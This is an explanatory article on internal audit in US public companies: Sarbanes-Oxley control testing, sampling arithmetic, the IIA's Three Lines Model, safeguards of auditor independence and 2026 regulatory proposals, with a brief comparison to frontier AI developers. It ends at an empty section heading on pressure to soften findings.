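# Internal audit between management's self-assessment and the external auditor's opinion

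## What internal audit is and where it sits

Internal audit is a function inside an organisation that evaluates its governance, risk management and controls and reports its findings to the board of directors. Nearly all the other people who check things in a company, from the accountant who reconciles the bank balance to the compliance officer who reads contracts, work for the managers whose operations they check, but internal auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires their head, the chief audit executive. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their international association, was founded in 1941, writes the profession's standards and has more than 265,000 members.

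Internal audit is best documented in public companies, where management, internal auditors and the external auditor all examine the same financial controls. In the United States this arrangement follows from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some writers on AI now propose that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, set up internal audit functions too. Whether the idea would transfer to them depends on what internal audit does in public companies.

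### Controls and how they fail

The IIA defines a control as any action that management, the board or anyone else takes to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. Sarbanes-Oxley concerns a narrower set, internal control over financial reporting, which consists of the processes that give reasonable assurance (a high level of confidence, short of certainty) that a company's financial statements are reliable.

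Suppose a company wants two people to approve every supplier payment before it is made. The second approval is the control. It guards against a clerk paying an invented supplier and against the more common mistake of typing an extra zero.

The control can fail in its design, if the payment software lets one person both enter and approve a payment. It can also fail in operation, if the software is sound but the approver lends a colleague her password before going on holiday, and a payment goes out that only one person has seen. Both are control deficiencies, because the control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or catch a misstatement in good time in the normal course of their work.

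A deficiency, or several together, becomes a material weakness when there is a reasonable possibility that a misstatement big enough to matter to investors will not be prevented or detected in time. A single unapproved payment of $4,000 at a company with billions in sales is far too small to meet that standard. But if the software lets any clerk release any amount, and nobody later compares payments with orders and deliveries, the potential misstatement is very large, even if only $4,000 has gone wrong so far. A careful monthly comparison may catch what the missing approval let through, in which case the deficiency remains minor.

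External auditors assess internal control over financial reporting under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to supervise them. Under this standard, a material weakness can exist even when the financial statements contain no material error, because the judgement is about what could happen. One material weakness is enough to rule out calling the company's control effective. Most US companies assess their control against the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations, and the external auditor has to use the same framework as management.

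### Three layers on the same controls

The first layer is management's assessment, required by Section 404(a) of Sarbanes-Oxley. Each year, a public company's management must state whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. The weakness of this assessment is that management is evaluating controls it runs itself.

The outermost layer is the auditor attestation, which Section 404(b) requires only of larger companies. An outside accounting firm gives its own opinion on the same controls. Under the PCAOB standard, the firm must gather enough evidence of its own to be reasonably sure whether material weaknesses exist on the date of management's assessment. It focuses on areas where the risk of a material weakness is highest, and it need not test a control whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement. It may therefore never test the two-approval rule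 at a small foreign subsidiary.

Internal audit sits between management's self-assessment and the external auditor's opinion. Its staff are inside the company all year, so they can test a payment rule in March, tell the finance department what is wrong, and test it again in September. They can visit small subsidiaries. They can also examine matters unrelated to the accounts, such as factory safety or data protection, because their remit covers the whole organisation.

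The Sarbanes-Oxley Act neither defines nor recognises internal auditing. The IIA (2026), an interested party, has asked Congress to add a definition as part of modernising the law. Without legal recognition, internal audit depends on professional standards, on what boards choose to set up, and on its usefulness to management and the external auditor. The external auditor can use internal auditors' tests in place of some of its own if it judges them competent and objective enough. It also examines internal audit as part of the company's controls. The PCAOB standard lists the internal audit function's activities among a company's "controls to monitor other controls", along with those of the audit committee, the board committee that oversees financial reporting and the auditors.

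Other countries arrange these layers differently. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* says that, for financial years from January 2026, boards applying the United Kingdom's governance code must declare whether their material controls, including financial, operational and compliance controls, were effective. The external auditor considers whether the declaration contradicts the accounts or anything learned during the audit, but gives no separate opinion on the controls. A British board that wants its declaration tested has to arrange that itself, and internal audit is the natural candidate.

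### The board's information problem

Directors must oversee a company that most of them do not work in. Before each board meeting, they receive papers written by executives. The IIA describes these as covering planned, actual and expected results, along with risks and what management is doing about them. The executives know the business far better than the directors do, so their reports are useful. But executives also choose what to measure and what to leave out, and their pay and reputations depend on how the results look. A director who reads that a risk is under control usually cannot tell whether it is.

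The external auditor helps with only part of this. Its opinions cover the financial statements and the controls behind them, and the opinion on controls applies to a single date.

Suppose the chief financial officer tells the audit committee that every supplier payment gets two approvals. Internal auditors check the approval records for sixty payments from the ledger and find that four have only one. The committee now knows that some payments lack a second approval, and that the chief financial officer either did not know this about her own department or did not mention it. The second finding is probably more useful, because the same pack of papers contained twenty other statements that nobody has tested. If all sixty payments had carried two approvals, the directors would have had some reason to trust those statements a little more.

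Internal auditors provide assurance, an evidence-based statement that others can rely on. The IIA describes it as a statement intended to increase confidence, which is slightly odd, because assurance is worth having only if it can also lower confidence. To let bad news through, the IIA wants the chief audit executive to report primarily to the board and meet with it privately, without management. It is less clear whether that is enough to keep employees candid about their own company's executives.

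### The Three Lines Model

The IIA's Three Lines Model (IIA, 2020) is the standard description of who does what. The IIA published it in September 2020 and lightly updated it in 2024. Its three lines differ from the three layers above. The first line is operating management and the second is risk and compliance staff; both belong to management and contribute to its assessment. The third line is internal audit. The external auditor is not one of the lines.

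| Role | What it does | Answers to | With the payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets how much risk is acceptable, delegates to management, oversees internal audit | Shareholders and other stakeholders | Asks whether the rule works |
| Operating managers (first line) | Deliver products and services, and own the risks | Senior executives | Enter and approve payments |
| Risk and compliance staff (second line) | Supply expertise, monitoring and challenge on risk | Management, and sometimes the board as well | Help to write the rule and follow up exceptions |
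| Internal audit (third line) | Gives independent assurance and advice | The board, with an executive handling day-to-day administration | Tests a sample and reports the result |
| External auditor | Gives the assurance that law or the board calls for | The audit committee | Gives an opinion on financial controls as a whole |

The scheme has six principles. Under Principle 1, governance needs a board that accounts to stakeholders, managers who act and manage risk, and an independent internal audit function that gives assurance and advice. Principle 2 makes the board responsible for ensuring that suitable structures exist, giving management resources and responsibility, and establishing and overseeing internal audit.

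Principle 3 groups operating managers and risk specialists together as management. A company may separate or blend their roles, but the people who run the business remain responsible for managing risk, so a bank's traders cannot pass that responsibility to the risk department. Support staff such as human resources count as first line, because the second line is only for work that focuses on risk.

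Principle 4 defines internal audit's task as providing assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective. Under Principle 5, that assurance is credible because internal audit is accountable to the board, has unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and is free from interference in planning and doing its work. Principle 6, that all of these roles create and protect value when they work in alignment, is so general that it is hard to disagree with or to think of an arrangement it would forbid.

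The sharpest distinction in the model is between risk specialists and internal audit. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and in some regulated financial institutions the law requires it. The IIA still holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, because their support and challenge are part of management's decisions. Internal auditors must stay out of those decisions. If they have recently run an activity, they cannot give assurance on it, and the board must bring in a qualified outsider to do so.

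### From "defense" to lines

The scheme is older than the IIA's version. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a seller of risk-management software, traces the phrase "three lines of defence" to a 2003 paper in which Britain's financial regulator observed that many firms already worked this way. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors drew a diagram of it in 2010, and the IIA adapted that diagram for *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), which spread the idea worldwide.

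The 2013 paper had the same three groups: managers who own risks, functions that oversee risks, and internal audit. Senior executives and the board were outside the lines, which served them. External auditors and regulators could count as additional lines of defence if everyone coordinated well. The IIA advised keeping the three lines separate and clearly identified, and accepted combining them mainly as an exception for small organisations.

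In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors dropped the word "defense" from its three lines model, after critics had objected that a business succeeds by taking risks as well as by guarding against them. The new model included senior executives as part of management. The lines became roles that people perform at the same time. They need not be separate departments or successive steps, so a single team could hold both first-line and second-line roles. External auditors became "external assurance providers", who add to the company's internal sources of assurance. Internal audit's position hardly changed. The 2013 paper already had it reporting to the board and acknowledged that the second line "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to directors.

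### The 2026 revision

The IIA circulated a new draft early in 2026 and published the adopted revision on 8 July 2026 as a statement of position, an official pronouncement of its global board. It replaces the earlier paper. Its full title is *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). According to IIA Nederland's *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position* (2026), a new graphic replaces the familiar diagram.

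The three lines keep their basic duties, and Protecht's commentary finds nothing materially different from 2020. The changes are of emphasis. The IIA now addresses the model primarily to boards. It says more about how assurance differs from advice, and much more about coordination, meaning that the people who check things should share plans and rely on one another's work where they can. The fullest form of coordination is integrated assurance, in which the board gets one combined view instead of several separate reports. The IIA's newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) quotes a passage of the new statement that calls it a more mature form of coordination but not a structural requirement. Few organisations are close to it. The newsletter reports a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 9% had a mature effort under way and 60%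 had either not begun or were at an early stage.

Some of the reported changes to the description of second-line roles are smaller than they look. Norman Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, welcomes the new description of these roles as expertise, support, monitoring and challenge in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026). He contrasts it with the 2020 version, in which he says they "oversee" the first line, but the 2020 paper already used nearly the same four words. His point about examples holds up better. In 2013 the IIA named six examples of second-line functions, including security, quality and compliance. In 2020 it listed objectives that such roles might focus on. He reports that the new version gives no examples, and that it is hard to tell whether an information security team belongs to the second line.

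The most consequential part of the revision concerns chief audit executives who also run other functions, as most do. In a North American survey reported in the IIA's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026), roughly 86% of them oversaw at least one area beyond internal audit, most often fraud investigation. The new statement reaffirms that an audit chief who takes on second-line responsibilities needs safeguards to protect the audit function's independence. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, had pressed this point in its comments on the draft. It warned that such arrangements blur roles and can leave auditors reviewing their own work, and it asked the IIA not to present them as the expected structure. It also worried that people would use the model as a checklist for marking boards down. According to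 Marks, the model's makers never intended that use, even in 2013, and told him its purpose was to explain internal audit's relationships with everyone else.

### Two meanings of "internal audit"

Outside the profession, and especially in writing about AI, "internal audit" often means any check that a developer runs on its own system, such as a test for biased outputs or a red-team exercise, in which staff attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. These checks can be excellent, but they are not internal audit in the sense above, because the people who run them usually report to the managers building the model. Under the Three Lines Model, their work is first-line or second-line.

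A red team examines a model, while an internal audit function would examine the arrangements around the red team. It would check whether the team ran the tests that company policy required, whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, and whether anybody quietly changed a threshold after seeing the scores. It would then report its findings to the board.

Despite the name, internal auditors do not have to be employees of the company they audit. Some companies outsource the function, and an accounting firm that runs a company's internal audit programme and reports to its board is doing internal audit.

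## How internal audit's tests feed management's own assessment

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires management to sign a conclusion about its financial controls every year, but managers can choose who does the testing behind it, and many choose internal audit. In KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025), 50% of companies named internal audit as the team that tests the design of their controls, and 53% as the team that tests whether the controls work in practice. The accounting firm surveyed 146 companies, some of them its clients, between April and June 2025 about their 2024 financial years.

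In 2004, when companies were preparing their first assessments, the IIA published *Internal Auditing's Role in Sections 302 and 404*. It allows internal auditors to help with nearly every step, but management cannot delegate or abdicate responsibility for the result.

### From accounts to controls

The work starts from the financial statements. Take the company whose supplier payments need two approvals, and suppose its finance team thinks an error of $10 million would matter to investors. Supplier payments of $1.2 billion a year are in scope, and a petty cash balance of $300,000 is not. The team traces each account in scope back to the offices and computer systems that feed it and asks what could go wrong there, such as a payment to an invented supplier or an invoice paid twice. It then picks the controls it will rely on to stop each error, known as key controls. The average company in KPMG's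 survey had 546 key controls in 2024, up from 463 two years before.

Internal audit did this scoping at 36% of the companies. The IIA's guidance rightly gives it only an advisory role, because leaving something out is a decision about how much risk to accept. If the team excludes a foreign subsidiary because its sales are small, and fraud is later found there, the chief executive cannot use internal audit's choice as an excuse.

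The next step is to document the controls, usually in a risk and control matrix. This table lists each risk, the control that addresses it, who performs the control, how often, and what record it leaves. In KPMG's survey, 83% of companies kept such a matrix and 70% kept flowcharts. Internal auditors often supply documents from their earlier audits, or help write new ones when the finance department is short of people. Management still has to decide what the controls will be. If an internal auditor drawing a flowchart of the payments process notices a missing approval and sets one up, the auditor has taken on part of running that process.

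A walkthrough then checks the documents against what people do. The tester picks one payment and follows it from the purchase order to the ledger, asking each person to show what they did and explain what they would have done if something had looked wrong. Only 28% of the companies in KPMG's survey followed a process from end to end. Most walked through one control or one part of a process at a time, which is quicker but can miss the gaps in between. For example, if clerks pay urgent invoices directly through the bank's website, a tester who checks only the approval screen will find nothing wrong. Following an urgent payment from the start would show that it never reached that screen. The external auditor joined at least some of the walkthroughs at more than nine companies in ten. Internal audit can lead the walkthrough, but the managers who run the process have to explain it and decide what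 to do about any gaps found.

### Testing design, then operation

The tester checks a control's design first, because a useless control doesn't help even if people always follow it. For the payment rule, she reads the list of who can enter and who can approve payments, then uses a copy of the system to try to approve a payment she entered herself. She also asks whether the approver sees the invoice and delivery note or only the amount, since the approver can't spot an invented supplier from the amount alone.

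To test operation, she draws a sample of payments from the ledger and checks that two different people approved each one and that both had the authority to do so that day. Tests of operation took 39% of the hours that companies in KPMG's survey spent on their Sarbanes-Oxley programmes, compared with 21% for design.

Sample size depends on how often the control runs. Judging by KPMG's categories, the usual sample is 20 or more items for a control that applies to every transaction, 10 or more for a daily one, and two to five for a monthly or quarterly one. An automated control may need only one test, because the program does the same thing every time until somebody changes it. Companies therefore also test who can change the software. Such general IT controls made up more than a quarter of the average company's key controls.

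Most companies (63%) test in two phases. Management's conclusion applies to the last day of the financial year, so a tester who did most of her sampling in July has to cover the remaining months later, which is called a roll-forward.

The IIA's 2004 guidance sets two conditions for this stage. Ideally, management designs the tests, and people other than those who own or operate the controls carry them out. Where internal audit does the testing, management, internal audit and the audit committee should agree beforehand how far its tests count as management's own. Management then decides whether the evidence is enough. KPMG's figures show who performed each activity in practice:

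| Activity in 2024 | Finance | Second-line staff | Internal audit | Outside provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 26% | 28% | 36% | 7% |
| Testing design | 11% | 17% | 50% | 19% |
| Testing operation | 10% | 12% | 53% | 22% |
| Coordinating fixes | 23% | 29% | 38% | 7% |
| Reporting to and coordinating with the external auditor | 29% | 23% | 40% | 5% |

Internal audit had the largest share of every activity, but its lead was widest in the testing.

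### What a clean sample shows

Suppose each payment has a chance *p* of breaking the payment rule by going out with only one approval. The chance that a randomly picked payment is in order is then 1 − *p*. If the tester picks *n* payments at random and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are in order is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a company makes 50,000 payments a year and 9% of them have only one of the two required approvals, 4,500 payments fail the control. A tester who checks 25 payments at random would still have about a 9.5% chance (0.91²⁵) of finding no failures. With 60 payments and a failure rate of 5%, that chance is about 4.6%.

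| True failure rate | Chance that 25 tests find nothing | Chance that 60 tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 4.6% |
| 9% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

A clean sample of 25 is decent evidence that the control fails less often than one time in eleven, but very weak evidence that it hardly ever fails. It does not establish a 90% chance that the true rate is below 9%, because the calculation starts from an assumed failure rate and gives the chance of a clean sample. To estimate the chance that the true rate is below 9%, the tester also needs some view of how likely a bad control was before she tested it. That view should probably be less optimistic for a company that has just replaced its payment software than for one that has changed nothing in years.

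The formula also assumes that she draws at random from the whole year. Suppose the approver lends out her password during a two-week holiday in August, and the rule is followed for the rest of the year. About 4% of the year's payments then have a false approval. A random sample of 25 from all twelve months will miss them more than a third of the time, and a sample from January to June will always miss them.

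An internal auditor can only sample from the list she has. If payments made through the bank's website are missing from the ledger extract that finance gives her, she won't find them however large her sample is. Testers call this issue the completeness and accuracy of information, and 55% of the companies in KPMG's survey said it was a moderate problem.

Samples for a monthly control are very small. If a monthly reconciliation went wrong in three months out of twelve and the tester looks at two months, she will miss the problem 55% of the time. The formula changes a little because she cannot pick the same month twice. Finally, an approval in the log proves that somebody clicked a button, but not that they read the invoice, which is harder to test.

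Sampling can also make a control look worse than it is. A control that fails only 1% of the time will produce at least one failure in 25 tests about 22% of the time, so a manager who calls a single bad payment a one-off may be right. He is likely to suggest testing another sample of 25. But if the true failure rate is 9%, counting only the better of two samples nearly doubles his chance of a clean result, from 9.5% to 18%. This is one reason for someone other than the manager to decide when sampling stops.

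### When control owners certify their own controls

The cheaper alternative is for the people who own the controls to assess them. Each quarter, for example, the head of payments fills in a form confirming that every payment had two approvals, or explaining any that did not. Self-assessment covers all 546 key controls and takes a few minutes per control. It also reminds people that they are responsible for the controls, and it can pick up changes, such as a new office or a colleague's departure, well before a tester arrives.

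Its weakness is that the owner reports only what she knows and is willing to write down. In the password example, the person filling in the form may be the person who lent the password. Even an honest owner can't report a software loophole she has never noticed. One can calculate the chance that a random sample will miss a given failure rate, but not the chance that a signed form will.

The IIA accepts self-assessment as an efficient way for management to document and assess controls, with internal auditors training the participants or chairing the sessions. Self-assessment is more doubtful when nobody independently tests the controls afterwards. In KPMG's survey, 13% of companies used self-assessment without independent testing for controls where the external auditor was not relying on the company's tests, up from 8% two years earlier. Skipping those tests may be reasonable for a small,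 stable control, but less so for controls over payments.

Combining owners' certificates with internal audit's tests would be better than using either alone. If the owners certify all their controls and internal audit tests a sample, each test also checks a certificate. An owner whose certificates are repeatedly wrong deserves more testing the next year.

### Rating, fixing and signing

When a test fails, management has to decide how severe the problem is. If internal audit finds that any clerk can release a payment of any size, for example, management can rate this as a deficiency, a significant deficiency, or a material weakness. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough for the people overseeing financial reporting to know about.

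Under the IIA's guidance, internal auditors identify the gap and help managers discuss it, and managers decide whether and how to fix it. The pressure is greatest here because a single material weakness prevents management from concluding that its controls are effective. A manager who disputes the finding will seldom deny that the payments lacked approval, and is more likely to argue that the monthly comparison with orders and deliveries would have caught any error in time. Internal audit should test that claim, because the rating depends on it.

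Line managers are responsible for fixing the control, so that internal auditors can test it again without judging their own work. If a company repairs a monthly control in November, the control will run only twice before a December year end, which gives the tester almost nothing to sample. A material weakness prevents a favourable conclusion unless the company has repaired it, and shown that it is repaired, by the last day of the year, so a repair on 10 January is too late.

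In the annual report, management must then state that it is responsible for the controls, name the framework it used, give its conclusion, and disclose any material weakness it has found. Under Section 302 of the Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer also sign a certificate every quarter confirming, among other things, that they have told the external auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

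Internal audit sometimes supports the executives' certification with its own certificate or opinion, but the executives still sign theirs and remain answerable if it is wrong. The audit committee may see little of the underlying detail. In KPMG's survey, 42% of companies gave the committee a high-level summary of key updates, 43% reported the significant issues, and only 15% reported the number of controls and all the deficiencies.

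### Who requires an internal audit function

Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention internal auditors, so a company could meet Section 404(a) with testers from its finance department or an outside firm.

Section 303A.07(c) of the New York Stock Exchange's listing manual requires each listed company to maintain an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. The company may outsource the function, but not to its external auditor. Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it within months, after companies objected to the cost.

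The New York rule may soon get weaker for newly listed companies, which now have one year to set up internal audit. According to Mondaq's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Function Transition Period*, the exchange asked in August 2026 to make that five years. It argued that newly public companies are already busy replacing accounting systems and hiring staff, and would build a better function if they had more time. It added that rules requiring an independent audit committee, management's assessment, the auditor attestation, and the executives' certificates protect investors in the meantime. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has the final decision.

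Chambers (2026), in *NYSE internal audit requirement*, calls five years too long, and the IIA has asked the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). Chambers and the IIA have a professional interest in the rule, but the exchange's own reasoning also weakens the case for the proposal. Controls are likely to fail at a company that is replacing its accounting systems and hiring new staff, and management's first assessments will come from people who have never done one.

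### Management's evidence from management's checker

In KPMG's survey, 33% of respondents gave over 60% of their internal audit hours to Sarbanes-Oxley work. The IIA (2026) wrongly cited the survey in letters to the PCAOB in May and August 2026 as showing that most respondents did so. KPMG's heading said that more respondents had passed the 60% mark than two years earlier, and the IIA seems to have read "more" as "most".

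The correct figures are still large. Another 19% of internal audit departments spent between 41% and 60% of their hours on Sarbanes-Oxley work, so it took most of the time at somewhere between a third and a half of them. KPMG asked only about departments that do some of this work, which pushes the figures up.

The trend is less clear than KPMG's heading suggests. The share of departments that gave over 60% of their hours to Sarbanes-Oxley work rose from 22% in 2022, which fits KPMG's (2023) finding that Sarbanes-Oxley testing took over 60% of the internal audit budget at a fifth of companies. But the share that gave 20% of their hours or less also rose, from 13% to 27%, and the share above 40% fell slightly. Departments seem to be moving towards the two extremes, but with only about 130 answers each time, the evidence is weak.

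Departments at the upper extreme are in an awkward position because the board set them up to check management, but they spend most of their time producing evidence for management's assessment.

At the testing stage, the IIA's 2004 table of recommended roles has internal audit both perform the tests of effectiveness and independently assess management's documentation and testing. Each role is sensible alone, but a department cannot independently assess tests it ran itself. When internal audit does the testing, the board gets one body of evidence where it might have expected two, and only the external auditor is left to check it.

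Testing management's key controls, which concern the financial statements, also leaves internal audit less time for other risks. If a department of ten people spends 60% of its hours on those controls, it has the equivalent of four people left for data protection, factory safety, computer security and everything else that could ruin the company. The IIA anticipated this and told chief audit executives to discuss the effect on their other plans with the audit committee, and to keep enough staff for work outside financial reporting.

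The result of a control test doesn't depend on who asked for it. Internal auditors who spend the year testing the payments process learn things they would never learn from reading policies, and they can report what they find to the audit committee. If they stopped testing for management, many companies would give the work to finance staff or go back to self-assessment, and management's conclusion would rest on worse evidence.

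This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer internal audit's tests to management's own, but it does not make them a separate check on management. Much depends on details that outsiders cannot see, such as whether the internal auditors choose the samples themselves and whether the audit committee hears when management overrules the auditors' view of a deficiency.

A company can reduce the conflict by having finance run the programme with its own testers while internal audit reviews their work. Larger companies come closer to this. In KPMG's survey, internal audit owned the whole Sarbanes-Oxley programme at 14% of companies with revenue of $25 billion or more and at 41% of those with less than $5 billion, presumably because smaller companies have no one else to run it.

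### Proposals to put internal audit into the law

Congress has lately shown some interest in reopening Sarbanes-Oxley, mostly because of its cost. In June 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the cost of compliance, and the IIA (2025) wrote to its leaders suggesting that they consider codifying the role of internal audit. After a public consultation that autumn, it published a full set of proposals on 17 March 2026. The IIA asked policymakers to

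- define "internal auditing" and the "internal audit function" in law, and recognise the profession's standards;
- re-examine Sections 302 and 404, with attention to how internal audit helps companies to comply;
- strengthen the partnership between internal and external auditors;
- look for savings through new technology and closer work with internal audit;
- bring internal auditors into regulators' policy discussions.

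None of these proposals would oblige a company to have an internal audit function or change who runs the tests. A legal definition could still help if it included accountability to the board, since a company could then hardly call a team "internal audit" if it reported to the finance director. The second proposal is harder to support unconditionally, because if the law came to recognise internal audit mainly for its help with Section 404, companies would have another reason to keep it working on management's evidence.

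The closest thing to an official reply has been discouraging. In June 2026 the PCAOB asked for comments on which auditing standards it should work on next. Its suggested topics did not include the use of internal auditors, although some commenters had already raised it. The IIA (2026) responded in August by asking the board to reconsider.

### If fewer companies need an attestation

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor attestation only for companies that have a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of at least $2 billion and have been reporting to the SEC for at least five years. The top category currently starts at $700 million and one year, and some smaller companies also need an attestation. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt. They are mostly small and account for about 6.5% of total public float, according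 to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*.

The comment period closed in July. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that Congress had meant lighter rules to be temporary relief for new companies, and that the proposal would make them the permanent default. Accounting firms also have reason to object because they stand to lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Umesh in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026). The SEC has not yet adopted the proposal, and A&O Shearman expects final versions of the agency's main reforms in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

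Management's duty under Section 404(a) would not change. With less attestation, internal audit's tests would often be the only ones an audit committee could use to judge management's conclusion. But one of the main reasons for testing so thoroughly would be gone, because no external auditor would then examine the same controls. KPMG, which sells help with such programmes, suggests in *The 404(a) opportunity* that boards ask how internal audit will fill this gap.

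The effect would be strongest at newly listed companies. Because of the five-year condition, even a very large one would need no attestation at first. If the SEC also approves the New York Stock Exchange's request, that company could go without internal audit for the same five years, and without the attestation that the exchange cited as reassurance. The external auditor would still audit the accounts, and might test some controls in doing so, but nobody independent of management would have to examine management's conclusion about the controls.

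## How internal audit is kept independent of management, and how that fails

An auditor who spends most of her year testing controls for management can still be frank with the board, as long as management cannot easily stop or punish her. Most of the profession's protections are in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Auditors must conform to them from 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the institute's affiliate in the UK and Ireland.

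The IIA distinguishes independence from objectivity. Independence is the audit function's freedom from conditions that would keep it from working without bias, while objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. A company can have one without the other. An audit department that reports to the board may still employ an auditor whose husband runs the payments team, and an unbiased auditor may work under a finance chief who cancels awkward audits.

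### What each safeguard prevents

The internal audit charter should settle disputes over what internal auditors may examine, such as when the chief financial officer tells them they can't review how the treasury department moves cash between the company's bank accounts. The chief audit executive drafts the charter, and the board approves it after hearing management's views. It has to state internal audit's purpose, its commitment to the Standards, its mandate, and its position and reporting lines in the company. The IIA allows a board to use the charter to limit internal audit to certain regions or to the financial statements, so a company can have a properly approved charter and still have large areas that nobody independent examines.

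Functional reporting to the board, usually through its audit committee, lets directors approve the charter, audit plan, budget and staffing. Management then can't block an audit by striking it from the plan or refusing to pay for it. If the budget is too small for the plan, the chief audit executive must tell the board the consequences. But directors mostly react to the plan in front of them, so independence can fail even when nobody interferes. An audit chief who knows that a review of executive expenses would annoy the chief executive can leave it out of her draft.

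On paper, the chief audit executive is well protected against dismissal. The board authorises her appointment and removal, so a finance chief who dislikes a report on supplier payments can't sack her for it. Her pay is poorly protected, because the IIA asks the board only to give senior management "input" on her appraisal and remuneration. Management could keep an awkward chief audit executive in her job but give her a poor bonus every year. The IIA advises against basing auditors' pay on the number of their findings, or mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, but does not make this a requirement.

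Some audit committees do more than the IIA asks. In Tapestry Networks' *The evolving role of internal audit* (2026), which draws on meetings of audit committee chairs from large US companies, one chair describes writing the chief audit executive's annual appraisal with the committee. This was not the norm in 2015, when management formally evaluated 61% of chief audit executives in North America, although audit committees often reviewed the result, according to the IIA's *Ethics and Pressure*, a report by the accounting professor Larry Rittenberg.

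Unrestricted access covers data, records, people and physical property. Without it, a manager who can't cancel an audit can still delay it, for example by taking six weeks to send the ledger. The IIA counts late delivery of information as interference, and the chief audit executive must report such incidents to the board when confirming internal audit's independence each year. Access rights are less useful against a manager who conceals that a record exists, since the auditors won't know to ask for it.

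Private meetings with the board let the audit chief discuss executives without them present. The IIA recommends at least one a year and regards quarterly meetings as better practice. Regular meetings help because requesting a special one alerts everyone that something is wrong. The audit chief should normally tell senior management about these discussions, unless they concern an executive's misconduct. If she and management disagree about a finding, she must give the board the facts so that directors can decide whether to step in.

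The IIA presumes that an internal auditor lacks objectivity about any activity she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. People tend to overlook their own mistakes and have reasons not to report the ones they notice. An auditor who ran the payments team until March should therefore not give assurance on it until the following March. If the audit chief also runs another department, someone independent from outside internal audit has to oversee any audit of that department. If her extra role was temporary, this requirement continues for twelve months after she gives it up.

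An outside assessor must review the internal audit function at least once every five years. The assessor compares the function's charter, methods, competence and plan with the Standards, and the board should receive the complete results directly, so that the audit chief can't edit them. Two companies may not review each other, but three or more may do so in rotation. A department can also assess itself and have an outsider validate the result, which costs less and is presumably less strict. Because reviews can be five years apart, a finance chief who began putting pressure on internal audit just after one review might have left the company before the next.

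Two provisions loosen these requirements. The IIA calls the board's duties "essential conditions", but an audit chief can agree with the board and management that one of them is unnecessary if she documents the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. If she disagrees, she records her objection and makes it available to the outside assessor. The IIA also lets "board" mean the head of the organisation or its senior managers where there are no directors, trustees or similar body. Internal audit could then report to the people it is meant to check and still follow the Standards.

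### Whom chief audit executives report to

The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveyed the heads of internal audit at about 370 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2025 for its *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026). It asked whom they report to functionally and whom they report to administratively, for expenses, staffing procedures and other daily matters.

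| Type of organisation | Functional line to audit committee or board | Administrative line to finance chief | Administrative line to chief executive or equivalent | Administrative line to another executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded | 95% | 78% | 9% | 11% |
| Financial services | 95% | 21% | 47% | 28% |
| Privately held | 83% | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| Nonprofit | 79% | 33% | 27% | 37% |
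| Public sector | 67% | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| All | 85% | 38% | 35% | 23% |

The foundation counted financial companies separately, so they are not included in the other rows. Only 29 privately held organisations and 34 nonprofits took part, and their figures are rough.

At public companies the functional line is nearly universal. The administrative line runs to the chief financial officer at almost four in five, although the IIA recommends the chief executive. The IIA says independence may be impaired when an audit chief reports administratively to the chief financial officer and audits something that officer manages. Its example is treasury, but the same is true of financial reporting controls, which dominate the work of many audit departments. Most public companies therefore run this risk in a large part of their audit plan.

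In the same survey, 80% of audit chiefs at publicly traded companies said they were responsible for the Sarbanes-Oxley programme. Under the Standards, their boards should get assurance on that programme from someone else. The external auditor's attestation provides some of that assurance at companies required to have one.

In the previous year's survey, 35% of audit chiefs reported to the chief executive, a share that a columnist in the IIA's magazine, Internal Auditor, called "not good enough". The share was unchanged in the next survey. He argues that auditors need the chief executive's attention. This is reasonable, but it treats the administrative reporting line as a matter of status, and a chief executive can also be the problem.

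Audit chiefs seem to have enough contact with the audit committee, since 89% had attended all of its meetings in the past year. Funding may be a bigger worry. The share who called their funding insufficient rose from 22% to 30% in a year, and the share whose budgets had been cut rose from 11% to 19%. Most of these cuts probably had ordinary causes, but an executive who wants fewer findings could get them by cutting the audit budget, and the cut would look like the others.

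### Pressure to drop or soften a finding

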